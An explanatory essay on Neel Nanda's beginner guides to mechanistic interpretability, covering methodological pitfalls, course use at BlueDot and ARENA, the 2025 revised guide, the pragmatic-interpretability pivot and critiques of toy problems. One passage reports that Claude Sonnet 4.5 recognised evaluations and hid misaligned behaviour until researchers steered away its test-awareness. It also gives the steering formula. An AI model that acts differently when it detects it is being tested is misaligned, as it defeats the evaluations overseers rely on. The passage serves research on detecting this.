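The fourth winner came from a team of nine that included Itay Yona, the reverse engineer whose advice Nanda had written up. They studied soft prompts, vectors that researchers train and put in front of a model's input in place of written instructions. The team trained several for the same task, mixed them in various proportions and found that the mixtures worked about as well as the originals. They concluded that the working prompts form a convex set, meaning that every mixture of two working prompts also works, though a few successful mixtures are far from enough to show this. Nanda was impressed by the technical difficulty but wasn't sure how much the specific results showed.

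### What to check before believing a result

Several of these mistakes are easy to catch. For example, anyone who changes an activation can first record its range on ordinary text. If the new value lies outside that range, as it did when Miller and Neo flipped the neuron's sign, a drop in performance is poor evidence about what the neuron normally does.

The comparison prompt needs similar care. Mathwin and Corlouer replaced the name with "That person", which removes the name as well as the gender. Patching will then also pick up parts of the model that only detect a name, so Nanda suggested using a name of the opposite gender instead. It helps to write down what differs between the two prompts and what stays the same, because patching can't find components that handle only what the prompts share. For example, swapping "apple" for "lemon" can't show how GPT-2 decides that it needs an article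 at all, because both words need one.

Beginners tend to trust percentages too much. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) later examined this problem in the well-studied circuit for indirect objects, for which earlier work had reported 87% recovery. The paper varied choices that look minor, such as whether to replace activations with an average or with values from another prompt. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit could match the model on average and fail on many individual sentences. A weekend team can repeat its main result with a second ablation method and plot the score for every prompt. Mathwin and Corlouer also found a circuit that outperformed the full model, and a result like that is a reason to run these checks before accepting it.

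The choice of metric can also change the result. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts. The subject's last token looked much more important when they measured the answer's probability than when they measured the logit difference. Both numbers come from the same run, so comparing them takes almost no extra work.

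The best way to test a description of a neuron is with text that differs slightly from the text that activates it. If a neuron activates on "Page: 1" and someone thinks it responds to numbers, they should also try "Page: 2", "Chapter: 1" and a "1" in an ordinary sentence. If only "Page: 1" activates it, the description was too broad.

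## Use in courses and how the advice was revised

No known course syllabus includes the quickstart guide itself. Course organisers assigned some of the material it links to, and more often assigned Nanda's research and notebooks, but students could have used all of these without seeing the guide.

### Reading courses

BlueDot Impact's introductory reading course on AI alignment, then called AGI Safety Fundamentals, was running when Nanda published the guide. Reynolds, who was a paid facilitator at the time, copied out the readings in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. The interpretability week has eight, plus an interview that Reynolds added, and Nanda wrote none of them. The 2023 version of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* has a longer list. Its optional readings include a paper that Nanda co-wrote at Anthropic, but none of his guides. The organisers probably had a different purpose from Nanda,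 whose guides are for people about to run experiments. Participants had about two hours to read about what the field had found.

Concrete Steps is an optional reading in a later version of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*. The core readings include Nanda's list of ways interpretability might reduce the risks from AI, and Charbel-Raphaël's opposing case, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. In *Unit 4* of a more advanced BlueDot Impact course, students read Nanda's analysis of grokking, in which a small model first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a general rule.

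The best-documented student use is a project from the March 2024 alignment course. In *Using Neuroscope to Explore LLM Interpretability*, Sims (2024) describes starting with a basic software engineering background and "no idea what a transformer was". The organisers encouraged participants to read less and do more, so Sims skipped the long tutorials and chose the easiest project from the list of 200 problems, which was to look for patterns in Neuroscope and test whether they held up. Nanda recommends almost the same project in the quickstart guide to people who want to avoid coding, but Sims describes finding it through the list. The project was a runner-up for the course's education and community prize.

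A spring 2023 computer science project page at Calvin University links to the hackathon, the 200 problems and Miller and Neo's write-up of the "an" neuron, but not to the guide Nanda wrote for the hackathon.

### ARENA

Nanda had much more influence on ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which teaches machine learning engineering for AI safety through weeks of coding exercises. O'Rourke and McDougall's *ARENA 2.0* describes the six-week course held in May and June 2023, which spent eight days on transformers and mechanistic interpretability. Participants built a transformer from scratch and then worked through a sample of research, much of it based on Nanda's open-source material. They liked this chapter best, and its median scores were 9 out of 10 for both intellectual challenge and structure. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* lists ARENA's chapter, with TransformerLens among the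 core exercises and grokking among the optional ones.

Nanda also borrowed from ARENA. The current fundamentals section of *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* is largely an annotated guide to tutorials by Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder.

By 2026 the course had changed a good deal. In January and February, ARENA taught 29 people in London, with Nanda as a guest speaker. The interpretability week still covered TransformerLens and the indirect object circuit. It also covered linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true. For its May and June course, ARENA added activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It also added attribution graphs, which show how a model's features influence one another and the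 output on a particular prompt.

Participants in the winter course rated their competence in mechanistic interpretability at an average of 3.7 out of 10 beforehand and 7.0 afterwards. In the summer the average rose from 3.7 to about 6.3. Several summer participants found the week too fast, and some got through only about half the material. One asked whether ARENA should spend less time on the subject, given what employers now want. Six of the 26 who finished had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six got their offers before the course began.

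These results provide very little evidence about the quickstart guide. The skill scores are self-ratings without a comparison group, and the summer course started with 27 people from 571 applications. The closest connection is an exercise Nanda recommended in the guide, building GPT-2 from scratch. One summer participant felt it had packed months of learning into a few hours, and the group's average confidence in building a small transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2.

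### The 2025 guide

In September 2025 Nanda updated a much longer guide for people who want to become mechanistic interpretability researchers. It seems to have replaced the quickstart guide on his website, where a copy of the older guide has an address ending in "quickstart-old". Buteau's *Lessons from Neel Nanda* quotes a sentence from the 2025 text and attributes it to a getting-started page on Nanda's site.

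| | Quickstart guide | 2025 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One weekend | At most a month of basics, two to four weeks of mini-projects, then sprints of one to two weeks |
| Building a transformer | Recommended but optional | Essential |
| Methods | Whatever the project needs | Activation patching, linear probes, using sparse autoencoders, and reading the texts that activate part of a model most |
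| Hardware | Free Colab notebook | Colab at first, then rented graphics processors |
| First project | An appealing entry from the 200 problems | A small extension of a paper, or open-ended work on a model with some odd behaviour |

Nanda still wants people to learn the minimum, start research, and return to theory when they need it. He now bases this advice on how quickly people can improve at each skill. Someone who writes and debugs an experiment finds out within hours whether it worked. Learning when to abandon a project takes weeks, and learning to have good ideas takes months. He therefore advises beginners to start with the skills they can learn quickly and borrow ideas from someone else, as beginners did when they chose from the 200 problems.

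Each mini-project lasts one to five days, and Nanda expects people to throw most of them away. He advises them to try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. He suggests, for example, taking a model trained to keep a word secret and trying as many methods as possible to find the word. Once people move on to longer sprints, he recommends switching projects after each one unless the work is going very well.

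Nanda has also changed his mind about which problems are worth solving. In the quickstart guide, he thought small models trained on algorithmic tasks were the most likely to give a satisfying result. He no longer recommends research on them, including follow-ups to his own work on grokking, because researchers already know that such models can sometimes be understood, and the models are too unlike real ones. He is also unenthusiastic about finding more circuits of attention heads, since researchers who found one often had no clear next step. That counts against the quickstart guide's suggestion of looking for the indirect object circuit in other models.

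He doesn't apply these warnings to a beginner's first mini-projects, which are only for practice. The quickstart guide was more ambitious, since a weekend project was supposed to teach the beginner and perhaps also produce something useful.

The 2025 guide also has far more on how to doubt a result, which the quickstart guide badly lacked. Nanda tells readers to assume that a finding is false until they have tried hard to disprove it, and to be most suspicious of exciting findings because they are more likely to be false. As an invented example, suppose that 30 of 100 early findings are true, and that 3 of the true ones and 14 of the false ones look exciting. An exciting finding then has a 3 in 17 (about 18%) chance of being true, compared with 30% for findings in general.

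### Advice on using language models

In January 2023 Nanda told hackathon participants to copy code from his demonstrations wherever they could. In 2025 he told people working through tutorials not to copy and paste code at all, and to use a language model only as a tutor. The advice differs because hackathon participants had to get their code running within a weekend, whereas people doing tutorials learn by writing the code themselves.

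He recommends heavy use of the best available models for reading and study. People can give a model a paper and their own summary of it, then ask for errors in the summary. Since models tend to flatter, he suggests presenting the summary as someone else's work and asking for harsh criticism. Checking the first model's answer with a second catches some invented facts, though both models can make the same mistake.

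Nanda is more permissive about relying on language models for research code, and thinks people who don't are making a mistake. He prefers editors that make it easy to read what the model wrote, and thinks more autonomous coding agents are bad for learning. If a model wrote most of the code for an important experiment, he advises the researcher to rewrite it by hand before publishing, in case of hidden bugs.

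Nanda expected this part to become outdated quickly, and it has. Newer models have replaced all the ones he named. ARENA asked its summer 2026 participants what else they wanted to learn, and working with coding agents was one of the most common requests. The advice to rewrite key experiments by hand will probably stay useful longest, because it depends more on how much harm an unnoticed error would do than on which model made it.

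### From full reverse engineering to practical tests

Nanda once hoped that researchers could reverse-engineer a whole model into something people understand. He now thinks this is basically doomed, and his new advice on problems follows from that change. He reads the evidence as showing that models have some understandable structure that drives their important behaviour, along with a very long tail of small, obscure rules of thumb. People can ignore the tail for many practical purposes, but not if they want a guarantee that a model will never deceive them.

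In December 2025 his team at Google DeepMind announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team was disappointed by progress on ambitious reverse engineering, including its own, and found that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act over many steps. More capable models had also made new questions testable. The team now chooses a goal that matters for safety and then a "proxy task", something researchers can measure today that should track progress towards the goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only when these fail.

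Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic. The company's tests of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model found no misaligned behaviour at all, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers compared its activations on prompts about being in a test with those on prompts about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference while the model ran:

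h_new = h − c × (h_test − h_real)

Here h is an activation, h_test and h_real are its values on the two kinds of prompt, and c sets the strength of the change. When the model was less aware of being tested, it showed misaligned behaviour roughly 8% of the time. Getting this result did not require knowing how the model recognised a test. Nanda thinks the field's years of work towards near-complete understanding contributed essentially nothing to it.

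His other example is his team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. For the first half of the year, the team mainly tried to improve how accurately these networks reconstruct a model's activations, and Nanda says he learned little from this. The team learned much more when it tested what the technique was good for. Sparse autoencoders did well when researchers didn't know what they were looking for, but linear probes and the kind of simple subtraction Anthropic used worked better for detecting or changing a concept they already had in mind.

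This is good evidence that methods should be tested on tasks, but weaker evidence that full understanding is impossible, since sparse autoencoders are only one way to pursue it. By contrast, when Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed his critique, he had become more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, though he still saw big problems with them.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* attacks the new approach as an unhappy compromise: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." Researchers did the older work in the hope that real understanding would prove useful in ways nobody could specify in advance. Another critic, replying to the announcement, doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them.

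Nanda leaves room for curiosity. His team explores freely for about two weeks, then looks for an objective task to check whether it has found anything true and useful. The disagreement is largely about whether an important idea would pass that check. A wrong idea will often fail within two weeks, but a good idea that needs a year might also fail in that time, and Nanda's examples don't show how often that happens.

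Nanda is still keen on studying how models think. In a July 2026 podcast that Buteau quotes, he said that understanding the "psychology" of language models is increasingly important, but that people should be more realistic about understanding every detail.

### Whether easy problems are a good way in

Nanda had invited newcomers into the field partly by promising them easy problems, but Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, thought the field already spent too much time on convenient problems. In an interview with AXRP (2023), he broadly agreed that the point of interpretability is to find and fix bugs in models. By that standard, explaining a tiny model trained for that purpose is worth little unless the method also works on models people use.

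Posting as scasper, he complained of "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems". He blamed this on a failure to see that mechanistic interpretability amounts to program synthesis, the search for a program that reproduces a given behaviour. This search quickly gets hard because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. A researcher studying a model trained to sort numbers already knows what a sorting program looks like, so they can guess what the model might have learned. Nobody has a comparable guess for most of what a large language model does, so success on problems like sorting may be weak evidence of success on large language models.

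The best support for Casper's argument comes from people who promoted the easy problems. Nanda conceded much of the point in his 2025 verdict on algorithmic models. Volunteers had also favored the problems where progress was easiest, and the spreadsheet for the 200 problems records far more results for algorithmic problems than for toy language models. ARENA encouraged this with a monthly series of algorithmic problems. O'Rourke and McDougall acknowledged in 2023 that mechanistic interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because it had so much teaching material, which is a poor reason for a field to grow.

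One defence is that understanding small mechanisms deeply can be useful in ways that are hard to predict. Casper found this plausible but vague, with some justification, since it could defend almost any toy problem. He accepted that toy problems in other sciences have led to theories that help with real ones, but answered with his point about program synthesis. A better defence is that interpretability is good training. O'Rourke and McDougall taught so much of it because learners get quick feedback, need little computing power or prior knowledge, and still meet many of the difficulties of alignment research. Neo's progress from a weekend project on one neuron to a research paper on what activates such neurons is encouraging, although we can't tell from one prizewinner what happens to most participants.

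Short projects can also show people whether the work suits them. When a reader asked how long to spend comparing research areas before committing to one, Nanda recommended trying the basics. Many applicants to his mentoring programme are new to the field and spend a weekend on a small project, and he expects this to tell them more about their fit than reading papers would. ARENA's surveys give this some support, since some participants evidently learned that they wanted to do something else. In summer 2026, 18 of 26 participants said their career goals had shifted at least partly. After the 2023 course, one of the most common changes was more interest in governance, which the organisers hadn't intended.

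The training argument is strong enough to justify a weekend on an easy problem. Casper's objection doesn't really weaken it, because he is objecting to people who then spend months on similar problems and count the results as progress on safety. The training argument still leaves open whether too many people are entering the field. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and described "enormous hype". In the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, even someone who defended interpretability agreed that junior researchers were probably putting too much weight on it.

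O'Rourke and McDougall planned to make ARENA more balanced after 2023, and McDougall has since written a chapter of exercises on other alignment research. One topic is why training a model on a narrow bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. Learners can now get the same quick feedback on problems much closer to those that worry safety researchers, so there is less reason to start with a model that sorts numbers.
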